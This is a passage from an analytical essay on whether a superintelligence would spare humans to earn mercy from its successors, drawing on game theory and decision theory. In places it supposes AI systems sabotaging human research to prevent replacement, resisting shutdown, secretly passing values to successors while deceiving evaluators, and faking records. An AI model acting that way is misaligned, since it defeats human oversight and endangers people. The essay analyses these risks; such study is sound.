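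An AI might still reasonably take the risk. Suppose it could make a million paperclips alone, while a successor would make ten million if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. If the AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of passing on the goal, building the successor gives it an expected six million. Salib's argument is stronger for an AI that already controls most of what it wants and has little to gain from a successor. Some improvements also seem fairly safe, such as running the same program on faster chips. Salib accepts that this is less risky, but points out that it might require building a semiconductor factory, which humans could notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities.

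### Successors that others build

The AI in Salib's argument can choose whether to build a successor, but today's AI systems help to build theirs because people tell them to. They do a growing share of the work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

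The same report describes work on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic wrote that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. It also wrote "We are not there yet" about whether AI could design its own successor without human help.

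Three months later, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. An AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

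Outsiders can't easily check such figures. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that nearly all the evidence comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. The most thorough outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted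 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

These figures don't refute Salib's prediction, because the systems aren't yet in a position to refuse. But they show that a successor can be built whether or not its predecessor wants one. If humans or rival AI systems kept building, a superintelligence could be surpassed even if it had decided not to improve itself.

A race could also push a superintelligence into improving itself. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models the choice as a game between two players, such as companies or countries. The players could also be two AI systems. A player that starts self-improvement gains 1, and each process started does expected damage *r* to both players. The table gives one player's payoff in each case.

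| Damage | Both go ahead | Only this player | Only the rival | Neither | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both go ahead and both gain |
| *r* = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Both go ahead, though both would prefer that neither did |
| *r* = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Neither goes ahead |
| *r* = 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Each does what it expects the other to do |

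The second row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which going ahead leaves each player 1/4 better off whatever the other does. In the last row, one process does as much damage as two, which might be the case if either alone could end civilisation. A player that expects its rival to go ahead may as well do the same, since the damage will happen anyway. But if each trusts the other to hold back, both will. So even players that agree about a large danger can end up building successors if they don't trust each other.

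Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people because they might be able to show each other their code, an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do, and at first there would be very few of them. They might even sabotage human research, by corrupting data or planting bugs, to stop people from building their replacements. He adds that they would have a motive humans lack, since people tend to stop running obsolete models.

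A single superintelligence might be able to stop the succession without anyone's cooperation. Bostrom calls a world with one supreme decision-maker, able to prevent any threat to its own position, a "singleton". Such a superintelligence could forbid rivals and keep its own design unchanged. It would then expect no successor, and so would have no prudential reason to be kind. Van Belle leaves open whether there would be one superintelligence or many, but recurprocity as a bargain depends heavily on the answer.

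Fear of a successor therefore gives a superintelligence only a limited reason to spare humans. The more it fears how a successor would treat it, the more reason it has to prevent that successor from existing. Sparing humans in the hope of similar mercy makes sense only if the superintelligence can't prevent the successor, or if the successor's benefits are worth the risk.

### Could it pass on its goals?

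In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed AI would try to keep its goals from changing. He imagined someone altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. Its future self would destroy what its present self wants to preserve, so by its present standards the change is terrible and it should resist. Bostrom calls keeping one's goals unchanged "goal-content integrity" and considers it useful for almost any final goal. Their reasoning also covers successors, because a successor with different goals could undo what its predecessor worked for.

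A superintelligence that succeeded in passing on its goals wouldn't need its successor's goodwill. If it wanted only paperclips and its successor wanted them just as much, it could let the successor melt it down to make more. Salib similarly writes in a footnote that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. The successor's general attitude toward weaker beings would make no difference to the superintelligence, and neither would its own record with humans.

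Passing on goals to a smarter system is hard even in theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to royal succession, in which a king wants his heir to carry on his purposes, but he can't rule on the heir's behalf. It adds that an agent may not fully understand its own goals, and so may not know what to pass on. A useful successor must also find plans that its predecessor wouldn't have thought of, so the predecessor can't check every plan in advance and has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

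One natural standard would be to accept only a successor whose reasoning the AI can prove to be reliable. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that an AI using this standard could approve successors that reason in a weaker formal system than its own, but not ones that reason in the same system or a stronger one. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that accepted good evidence instead of proof might avoid this limit, as humans do when they trust their own reasoning.

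Small errors could also build up over generations. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that when agents optimise imperfectly, their alignment with the original goal can deteriorate exponentially as they modify themselves. Limited knowledge about the world didn't have this effect in its model. For example, if each new generation had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the chance of the original goals surviving all 20 of the first 20 steps would be only about 36 per cent. A superintelligence could therefore be confident about its immediate successor and still worry about later ones. But those later systems would be many generations removed from anything it did to humans, so kindness to humans would be a poor way to influence them.

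### What does it stand to lose?

Even if its successor has different goals, a superintelligence must have something at stake for *b* to be above zero. What is at stake depends on whether it wants to survive or wants only its goals achieved. Suppose the founder of a hospital learns that the board wants to replace her. If she cares only about the patients, she will ask whether her replacement is better at the job. If she also wants to keep the job, she loses something even when the replacement is better.

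For an AI that wants to survive, good treatment means its successor keeps it running, or at least doesn't erase it, and leaves it enough resources. Most people would want something similar from a superintelligence. For an AI that wants only its goals achieved, good treatment means its successor pursues those goals or leaves room for them. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would prefer a successor that destroyed it and made them to one that looked after it and forbade them. It would still have a reason to survive if nobody else would make paperclips.

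Salib gives a reason to expect many AI systems to care about achieving their goals themselves. Developers usually reward a system for what it does itself, because rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip, for example, would teach it very little. A system trained to make paperclips might therefore learn to want *its own* paperclips. It would then need to survive to get what it wants, and even an exact copy would be a rival if the copy wanted to make its own paperclips too.

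Some people want to build AI that has no interest in surviving. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes a design in which an AI places no value on its continued existence and can't pursue survival as a means to its other goals. The aim is to remove its motive to deceive people or resist shutdown. If the design worked, it would also remove any reason for the AI to spare humans in order to save itself. Humans may still be better off, since an AI that wants to survive has a possible reason to harm them now and only an uncertain reason to spare them.

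The stakes also depend on whether a superintelligence counts its successor as itself. Petersen thought software would draw no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a descendant. An AI that agreed, and wanted only to survive, might feel no more threatened by an upgrade than a person does by growing older. It wouldn't need mercy from a superior successor, because it would regard that successor as itself.

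If a superintelligence cares about its goals, however, it could still lose them to a successor it regards as itself. When readers raised this question about Salib's argument, Salib replied that an AI risks losing its goals whether it builds a separate successor or rewrites its own code. After the change, the new system would want to keep its new goals. A young socialist may want to avoid becoming a banker even if she knows the banker would still be her. So whether a successor is the same AI matters a great deal to an AI that wants to survive, but much less to one that wants only its goals achieved.

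### The control dilemma

The Golden Rule can protect humans only if a superintelligence has some influence over its successor but not enough to feel safe. A superintelligence that can shape its successor can secure what it wants directly, so it needn't rely on the rule. But if it has no such influence, treating humans well may not affect how the successor behaves.

We can extend the earlier arithmetic to this middle case. Let *s* be the chance that the superintelligence succeeds in giving its successor its own goals. If it succeeds, it gets what it wants whether or not it spared humans. If it fails, having spared humans might still make the successor kinder, and *i* is how much this raises the chance of good treatment. Then

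*D* = (1 − *s*) × *i*.

Both *s* and *i* probably depend on how well the superintelligence understands the way more capable minds acquire their goals. Suppose the two are equal. *D* is then *s*(1 − *s*), which is zero at both ends and never more than 0.25. With the earlier values of *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, *D* must exceed 0.4 for the bargain to be worthwhile, so it never is. If sparing humans means giving up only 0.05 (*c* = 0.05), *D* must exceed 0.01, and the bargain is worthwhile whenever *s* is between about 1 and 99 per cent. On these assumptions, partial influence could be enough to make a superintelligence leave humans a small preserve, but not to make it give up anything it badly wanted.

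A superintelligence might have no part in building a rival's system, but that system could still learn from its example, most likely through training data. Today's language models learn first from a large body of text, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the way this text depicts AI systems influences how well aligned the resulting models are. In one of its test questions, a model has to imagine designing its own successor. It can follow the official specification and let its own preferences disappear, or secretly give the successor its own values while deceiving the evaluators. If earlier systems' behaviour becomes part of the text later ones learn from, it could affect how the later ones answer such questions.

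However, whether this helps the superintelligence depends on what lesson the successor draws. From a record of a superintelligence sparing humans, the successor might learn that the strong should spare the weak, which would help the superintelligence. It might learn that an AI should spare its makers, which would help only if the superintelligence had helped to make it. Or it might learn that AI systems should spare humans, and then protect humans while scrapping its predecessor. Like the system that collected useless keys, the successor could learn a rule that fits every example it saw and still not do what the superintelligence hoped.

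The superintelligence might also falsify the record. Models learn from descriptions, so it could fill the training data with stories about merciful machines while treating humans however it liked. That would give it the influence without the cost *c*. But a more capable successor might find out, perhaps from physical traces or other systems' records, and learn that predecessors lie. Real kindness has the advantage that a true record needs no upkeep and can withstand investigation by a smarter mind.

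Even then, kindness to humans uses resources that could go elsewhere. If spending *c* on research into controlling its successor would raise the superintelligence's chance of success by more than sparing humans would raise its chance of mercy, it should choose the research. Once it had done all it could to control its successor, it might still spare humans as a precaution that took few resources, in case that control failed. The precaution would be worth more if the successor had its own reasons to reward those who had treated weaker beings well, because the superintelligence would then not need to influence its successor's goals.

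## Could rewards and punishments sustain the rule from one generation to the next?

The simplest selfish reason to treat someone well is that they can return the favour. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will lose this reason as they surpass humans. An agent that helps only to get something in return will help when it expects to receive more than it gives. An AI about as capable as a person might gain from working with people, but a far more capable one would gain very little. He compares our position to that of ravens. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, which have little to give in return. He expects AI systems to keep cooperating with one another, because they would still have things to trade, but not with humans.

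Humans could try to make a deal with an AI while they still control the power stations and chip factories. But direct reciprocity gives the AI no reason to keep its side once it can run them itself.

### Living off human output

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) suggests that humans could still have something to offer. It describes a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans but wants their zinc. Even if the superintelligence could mine zinc better than people, it might leave the mining to them because its computing power would be worth more on harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. It could then seize everything humans have, or take a share each year and leave them enough to keep producing.

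Suppose seizing everything brings the superintelligence *S* in the first year and a smaller amount, *s*, in every later year, because people who have lost everything produce less. Taxing them brings *T* every year. Let *δ* be what a unit of zinc next year is worth to the superintelligence today, as a fraction of a unit now. Thompson shows that taxing is at least as good as seizing when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

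If *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, *δ* must be at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He thinks humans would do even better if they could flee to a rival superintelligence, because each superintelligence would have to take less to keep them. Even a superintelligence with only one chance to steal might pay humans in advance if they refused to produce more than they needed to live on.

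This might keep humans alive, but it isn't the Meta-Golden Rule, because the superintelligence would spare humans for what they produce, as a farmer feeds dairy cows, even if it were certain it would never have a superior. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also covers slavery, in which the superintelligence would provide food, healthcare and education only as far as they raised output. The motive disappears once machines can make better use of the land and energy that humans need.

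Expecting a successor could weaken this motive. If the superintelligence sees a 60 per cent chance each year that a successor will take over and end its income, next year's zinc is worth at most 40 per cent as much to it as this year's. In the example above, it would then do better to seize everything now.

### Pensions for the powerless

Under indirect reciprocity, the reward for helping comes from someone other than the party you helped. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that this can sustain cooperation among people who never meet again. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* summarises their model, in which everyone has an "image score" that rises by one point when they help someone and falls by one when they refuse. People help only those with a positive score. It can therefore be in your interest to help someone who will never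 return the favour, because others will see that you did.

A successor might similarly look at how a superintelligence had treated humans. But in Nowak and Sigmund's model, people take turns needing help, so everyone has a reason to protect their own score. A successor may never need anything from the superintelligence or from humans, so it would need some other reason to care how the superintelligence treated humans.

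Economists have studied a similar problem in pensions. Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, describes a "pension game" that Peter Hammond devised in 1975. Each person lives for two periods, earns an income only when young, and can't save. The young would be richer now if they gave the old nothing, and the old can't repay them. But the young may still pay if they expect the next generation to support only those who supported their own elders. In Rangel's version, a generation that fails to pay gets nothing in old age, and payments then resume, so only the offenders are punished.

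Other economists have found that such arrangements can work in many settings. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argues that people cooperate more when they belong to an organisation that will outlast them. He also finds that it can be best to give the hardest tasks to the youngest workers, who have the most future rewards to lose. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves that almost any outcome that benefits everyone can last if the players' lives are long enough and overlap for long enough.

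In the AI version, humans are the pensioners, the first superintelligence is the working generation, and its successor is the next one. The superintelligence spares humans because its successor will spare it only if it has spared them. The successor follows this rule because a later system will judge it in the same way.

The overlap matters here too, because a successor that deletes the superintelligence as soon as it takes over can't reward it afterward. A superintelligence that cares only about its goals could still benefit if the successor carried on its projects. But a superintelligence that knew it would lose everything next week, however it behaved, would have no selfish reason to spare humans until then.

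Rewards and punishments also depend on the order of events. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld imagines a line of people in which each can help only the next. He points out that these incentives can't work there, because nobody's choice affects the person who could help them. The AI chain avoids this problem only because the successor chooses later and can see how the superintelligence treated humans. If the successor had already chosen, or couldn't find out how humans were treated, the superintelligence would need another motive to treat them well.

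### How likely must a judge be?

We can now quantify *D*, the difference that sparing humans makes to the superintelligence's chance of good treatment. Let *p* be the probability that a successor appears that treats the superintelligence well only if it believes the superintelligence treated humans well. Let *e* be the probability that this successor misjudges how the superintelligence treated humans.

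If the superintelligence spares humans, the judge treats it well with probability 1 − *e*. If it doesn't, the judge treats it well only by mistake, with probability *e*. The difference is 1 − 2*e*. A successor that ignores the record treats the superintelligence the same either way, so it adds nothing to *D*. Therefore

*D* = *p*(1 − 2*e*).

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, as before, *D* must exceed 0.4.

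| Chance of a judge (*p*) | Chance of misreading (*e*) | *D* | Expected gain (*D* × *b*) | Net gain after paying *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the last row, the judge does no better than chance, so the superintelligence gains nothing from a good record even though a judge is likely to appear. With an error rate of 10 per cent, *p* must be above 0.5 for the superintelligence to gain by following the rule. If it gives up only 0.05 by sparing humans, instead of 2, the threshold falls to 0.0125.

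### Why would the successor judge?

So far *p* is just an assumption. Whether it could be high depends on what a judge would gain by judging.

The threat of punishment is easy to believe, because the successor can punish a superintelligence that destroyed humans by withholding help, which saves the successor's own resources. The promise of a reward for sparing humans is harder to believe, because the successor has to give something up to keep it. A selfish successor will do that only if it expects a third system to judge it in turn, and the third system needs the same expectation about a fourth. The superintelligence therefore has to trust a series of future judges, most of which it will never meet.

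Successors might ignore how their predecessors behaved. If the superintelligence expects its successor to do so, it has nothing to gain from sparing humans. If the successor expects the same of the third system, it has no reason to reward the superintelligence. When every system ignores the record and expects the next to ignore it too, none can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium. As Rangel notes, the pension game always has an equilibrium in which nobody pays, and game theory has no fully satisfactory way to rule it out. People can start a pension scheme by passing a law or making speeches about it. The first superintelligence would have to start by sparing humans, before it had seen any successor spare its predecessor.

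Even successors that wanted to judge would need a good rule for judging. Suppose the superintelligence has wiped out humans, and its successor rightly refuses to help it. Under Nowak and Sigmund's image scores, that refusal lowers the successor's score, and the third system may then punish it for a justified refusal. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes this as a dilemma, since helping those who refused to help others also erodes cooperation. In Roberts's model, cooperation is much steadier when people can choose whom to help. A successor could choose among several older systems and keep only the kindest, but it would have no such choice if there were just one.

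The third system could also judge by a more forgiving rule. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes work by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, who found eight rules for assigning reputations, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation going even when people sometimes make mistakes. Under these rules, refusing to help someone with a bad reputation doesn't count against you. But the third system must then know why the successor refused, which means knowing what happened to humans long before.

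Humans' treatment of animals also makes them an awkward first generation to support. If each system supports only those who supported beings less intelligent than themselves, a superintelligence could conclude from factory farming that humans don't qualify, and a successor with the same standard would agree. Rangel's version avoids this problem because the first old generation receives support without having earned it, and humans could be given a similar exemption.

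But others might then want an amnesty too. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000) argue in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations* that later generations in the same situation as the first must do as well as the first did. A superintelligence could destroy humans and then invite its successor to start a new scheme, with the superintelligence as the first pensioner. If the successor would accept, the threat of punishment wouldn't deter the superintelligence. The amnesty protects humans only if it is available just once, and it isn't obvious why later systems would treat it that way.

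Unlike pensioners, humans and old AI systems might not die. The successor would then have to support both humans and the first superintelligence, and each later system would have one more dependant. In the first row of the table, the reward is worth 3.2, which is enough to justify spending 2 on one dependant but not 4 on two. The scheme could still work if systems grew rich quickly. For example, if the successor's greater wealth reduced the cost of each dependant to 0.2, supporting both would cost 0.4.

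### When the last generation is known

Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly four AI systems, perhaps because the fourth will reach a physical limit on computing. No later system will judge the fourth, so if it is selfish, it won't help the third, whatever the third did. The third can foresee this, so it has no reason to help the second. The second therefore has no reason to help the first, and the first has no reason to spare humans. The scheme fails even if the fourth system is thousands of years away.

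Game theorists call a similar result the Chainstore Paradox. A shop chain faces a series of possible competitors, one in each town. In the last town it has nobody left to scare off, so it won't start a price war there. The same reasoning then applies to the town before, and so on back to the first, even though it seems that the chain should fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

The scheme can unravel even when no one knows which system will be last. Suppose the first superintelligence sees an 80 per cent chance that another system will follow it, the second sees 70 per cent, the third 60 per cent and the fourth only 45 per cent. Every system would judge if doing so were worthwhile, and each misreads the record 10 per cent of the time. The fourth has a *D* of at most 0.36, so supporting the third isn't worthwhile. If the others can work this out, the third has no incentive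 to support the second, and so on back to the first, which has no incentive to support humans. The scheme therefore fails even though the first superintelligence's 80 per cent is well above the required 50.

If the chance that another system would follow never fell too low, the scheme wouldn't unravel in this way. But there would still be an equilibrium in which everyone expects neglect. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* doesn't treat endless repetition or an uncertain ending as a satisfactory way out of the paradox.

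A system that judged out of conviction would be a better solution. If the fourth system believed in rewarding mercy, it would support a deserving third system even with no system above it to reward or punish it. The third would then have a selfish reason to support a deserving second, and so on down to humans. One principled system could give several selfish ones a reason to behave well, as long as they expected it to appear. The moral arguments therefore matter to selfish systems too, but only if some later system acts on them.

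### What can later systems know?

The pension scheme depends on people knowing what happened far in the past. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, finds that even mild limits on this knowledge can prevent the scheme from working, unless people choose partly at random. Even then, support between generations falls to zero when Bhaskar lets people's preferences vary slightly. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, also finds that cooperation fails in certain kinds of game when newcomers can see only recent events.

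To see why forgetting does so much damage, suppose each AI system can see only the last two decisions before its own. The third system knows how the first treated humans and how the second treated the first. The fourth will know how the second treated the first and how the third treated the second, but not how the first treated humans. So the fourth can't tell whether the third took the humans' fate into account, and will treat the third the same either way. The third then has no reason to take it into account, and looks only at what the second did. But if every system looks only at the last decision, the same argument shows that it has no reason to consider that decision either. No system's choice then depends on the past, and *D* is zero.

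AI systems might be able to keep much better records than people do, and a complete, permanent log of every system's decisions would remove this problem if whoever wrote it could be trusted. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) studies the role of memory and communication when newcomers haven't witnessed what happened before they arrived. A successor would be in that position, and its main source on what happened to humans could be the superintelligence it is supposed to judge.

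A superintelligence that had seized most of the Earth might keep a few thousand contented people in a pleasant valley and delete the records of everyone else. To allow for this, let *g* be the chance that the judge mistakes a good record for a bad one, and *f* the chance that it mistakes a bad record for a good one. Then

*D* = *p*(1 − *g* − *f*).

If *p* = 0.8, *g* = 0.1 and faking raises *f* to 0.5, *D* falls from 0.64 to 0.32, and sparing humans is no longer worthwhile. But *f* would stay low if the more capable successor detected the forgery.

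### Kindness to humans or loyalty to AI?

A successor that reads the record perfectly might not care about kindness to humans. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will have far more in common with one another than with us, and that evolution would therefore tend to make them favour their own kind. He notes that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. Groups that cooperate well internally can be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to other troops. If a superintelligence left half the Earth to humans, a successor that favoured its own kind might see it as a traitor that had wasted resources belonging to AI.

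Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a successor that rewards kindness to humans and a 30 per cent chance of one that punishes it as disloyalty, and both misread the record 10 per cent of the time. The two kinds of successor partly offset each other, so *D* is (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.8, or 0.16. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, the superintelligence would lose a net 1.2 by sparing humans. If the successor were more likely to punish kindness than to reward it, *D* would be negative and the superintelligence would have a reason to harm humans even if *c* were zero.

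A practical successor might instead want to know whether the superintelligence was safe to keep around. Mercy towards humans would be some evidence that it didn't destroy others whenever it could. But the successor would mainly need to know how the superintelligence treats those above it, and obedience would be better evidence of that. A follower of Sagan's Tin Rule, who flatters superiors and bullies inferiors, could easily pass a test of obedience.

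Game theory doesn't favour a rule of sparing humans over other rules. Rangel's main result is that selfish voters will pay to protect the environment for people not yet born if they expect later voters to support their pensions only in return. Whether this arrangement can last doesn't depend on how much good the protection does. A chain of AI systems could likewise make support depend on sparing humans, on building more computers, or on clearing humans off land they wanted. Any of these conditions could last if every system expected the next to enforce it.

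## Can similar reasoning give a motive where no reward is possible?

A successor might never find out how the superintelligence treated humans, or might not care. The superintelligence could then expect no reward for sparing humans, but it might still have a selfish reason to spare them. If the successor reasons much as the superintelligence does, the superintelligence's own choice is evidence of what the successor will choose.

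### Hofstadter's letter

The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this kind of reasoning famous in 1983, when he asked 20 friends and colleagues to play a game for an article in *Scientific American*. Each had to decide, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect. In the simplified version that Oesterheld uses, a player who cooperates gives $2 to each of the other 19, and a player who defects gets $5. The players care only about their own winnings, and they know they all think about such problems in similar ways.

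You end up richer by defecting, whatever the others do. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players instead of two.

Suppose the other 19 are exact copies of you, reading the same letter in identical rooms. If the same brain in the same situation always reaches the same decision, you will either all cooperate and get $38 each or all defect and get $5 each. You can't get your best outcome, which is $43 for defecting while all the others cooperate, so it seems better to cooperate. Small differences between the copies hardly matter. If one of them is better at basketball than you, you can still be nearly sure it will decide as you do.

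Hofstadter thought the players didn't need to be copies. If they are all rational, and there is one rational answer, they will all find it, just as schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 all get 39. He used the term superrationality for choosing on the assumption that agents who reason as you do will make the same choice.

His friends mostly disagreed. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, and some of the six had other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. One of the defectors assumed that everyone thought as he did. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, guessed that a third of the others would cooperate, and calculated that he would then earn about three times as much by defecting. Hofstadter would say he was wrong to drop the assumption at the last step, because if the others thought as he did,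 they would do the same calculation and defect too.

### Causes and clues

Philosophers disagree about whether you should cooperate even with an exact copy of yourself. Under causal decision theory, you judge an act by what it would bring about. Your choice has no effect on a copy in another room, so you should defect. Under evidential decision theory, you judge an act by how well you would expect things to go if you learned that you had chosen it. Cooperating is strong evidence that your copy will too, so you should cooperate.

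The evidential view can look like wishful thinking, since your choice seems to change your prediction of the copy's action but not the action itself. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a blog post from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), replies that the same is true of flipping a light switch. It argues that if the universe follows fixed laws, nothing happens that wasn't already going to happen, and all anyone can do is pick the act that makes the desired result most likely. A causal decision theorist can answer that flipping the switch still causes the light to turn on, whereas your choice has no effect on the copy.

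There is also a well-known type of case in which following the evidence seems foolish. In an example by Yudkowsky, which Oesterheld discusses, people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses than people who don't. Gum protects the throat, but a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit of chewing. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Giving up gum would be evidence that you lack the gene, but it would only make you more likely to die.

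Oesterheld thinks the two cases differ because one physical cause produces both the choice and the disease in the gum case, while two copies match because they work through the same reasoning. Some newer decision theories account for this difference and recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with the copy. He also doubts that an evidential decision theorist would give up gum. If someone abstains because they read the study, their decision is weak evidence about whether they have the gene.

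An AI and its successor might both be kind to weaker beings because their developers trained them on the same material. The AI's kindness would then be a sign of their shared training, much as chewing is a sign of the gene. But if the AI was inclined to be cruel and made itself be kind just to get good news about its successor, it would learn nothing new about the training. Its kindness is useful evidence about the successor only if it results from reasoning that the successor is likely to repeat.

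A superintelligence couldn't settle this dispute by experiment. If it cooperated with a copy and did well, a causal decision theorist would say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, and that the superintelligence would have done even better by defecting. Oesterheld accepts that superrationality is untestable in this sense. So whether a superintelligence would accept the argument may depend on how its developers built it, or on which side it finds more convincing.

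Even a causal decision theorist can sometimes have reason to cooperate. If you learned tonight that someone would copy you while you slept and that you would play against the copies tomorrow, you would want to train yourself to cooperate before going to bed, because the copies would inherit the training. A superintelligence about to build a successor from its own code could make a similar commitment. But it would do better to program the successor to spare its builder, and that rule wouldn't protect humans. The superintelligence also couldn't bind a system that someone else built.

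### Drescher on helping those who cannot repay you

Drescher, in *Good and Real* (2006), extends the reasoning to morality. He starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in a closed one. You can take both boxes or only the closed one, which contains the million only if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theorists take both, because the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. In a survey of philosophers cited by Oesterheld, about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour both.

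Drescher favours taking one box. He also thinks the prisoner's dilemma is arguably a version of the same problem, since the other player's choice, like the contents of the closed box, is outside your control but likely to match your own decision. Bayesian Investor's *Good and Real* (2009), a review of the book, describes the argument about Newcomb's problem as one of the main steps in an attempt to derive "ought" from "is".

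Drescher calls superrationality "subjunctive reciprocity". Oesterheld explains that it removes the need for anyone to repay you. Suppose you find a wallet in a city that you will never visit again. Its owner can't do anything for you. But if your reasoning leads you to return it, other people who reason the same way will probably return wallets too, and one of them may find yours. The person who helps you doesn't have to be the person you helped, or know what you did.

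This comes close to giving a superintelligence a selfish reason to spare humans, who can't repay it. But the analogy with Newcomb's problem is weaker for a superintelligence and its successor than for two copies. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied you, and its record shows that its guesses match people's choices. A successor might never have studied the superintelligence, and the superintelligence has no record of how well its own past choices have matched those of more intelligent beings.

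Oesterheld accepts much of Drescher's account but doubts that it yields an "ought". He imagines an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because the authorities punish anyone who doesn't. She has found a clever way to serve her existing goals, but few philosophers would say she has discovered a new morality. Similarly, a superintelligence that spared humans for superrational reasons would still be acting for its own benefit, and humans would lose their protection if it changed its mind about decision theory.

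### From a circle to a ladder

Oesterheld tests the idea with several games in which players can't help those who help them. In the *donation circle*, six players form a ring, and each can either give the next player $5 or keep $2. If they play many rounds, they might cooperate for ordinary selfish reasons, because a player's generosity can travel around the ring and come back. But this fails if even one player doesn't pass it on. Superrational cooperation requires only that your choice be good evidence about what the player before you will do, so it works as well with 600 players as with six, and in a single round.

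The *donation ladder* is the same game played in a long line instead of a ring. Each player can give the next one $5 or keep $2. The first player has no one to receive from and the last has no one to give to, but players don't know their positions. Rewards and punishments can't work here, but superrational players still have a reason to give. Since the line is long, there is probably someone before you in a situation just like yours. If you give, that player probably gives too, and you get $5 instead of $2.

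The ladder starts with the strongest player, who can help others but whom nobody can help. AI systems would arrive in the opposite order, with humans first and the most powerful system last. So the player just before you on the ladder corresponds to your successor in the AI chain, and the player just after you corresponds to the weaker beings who came before you. Because this reversal can be confusing, it is easier to think of players as above or below one another.

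The stages of a person's life form a similar ladder. At 30, you can save money for yourself at 70, but your older self can't pay you back. Oesterheld suggests that you might still save even if you cared only about how you feel now, because if you reason this way at 30, you probably reasoned the same way at 20 and so left yourself some savings to enjoy today.

### How alike must they be?

Real agents won't match perfectly, so Oesterheld works out how strong the evidence must be. P(C|C) is the probability that the agent above you cooperates if you do, and P(C|D) is the probability that it cooperates if you defect. (Here D means defect, not the *D* used earlier.) As before, *b* is the gain from good treatment and *c* is the loss from giving it.

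If you cooperate, you can expect P(C|C) × *b*. If you defect, you save *c* and can still expect P(C|D) × *b*. Cooperating therefore pays when

P(C|C) × *b* > P(C|D) × *b* + *c*,

which rearranges to

*b* > *c* / [P(C|C) − P(C|D)].

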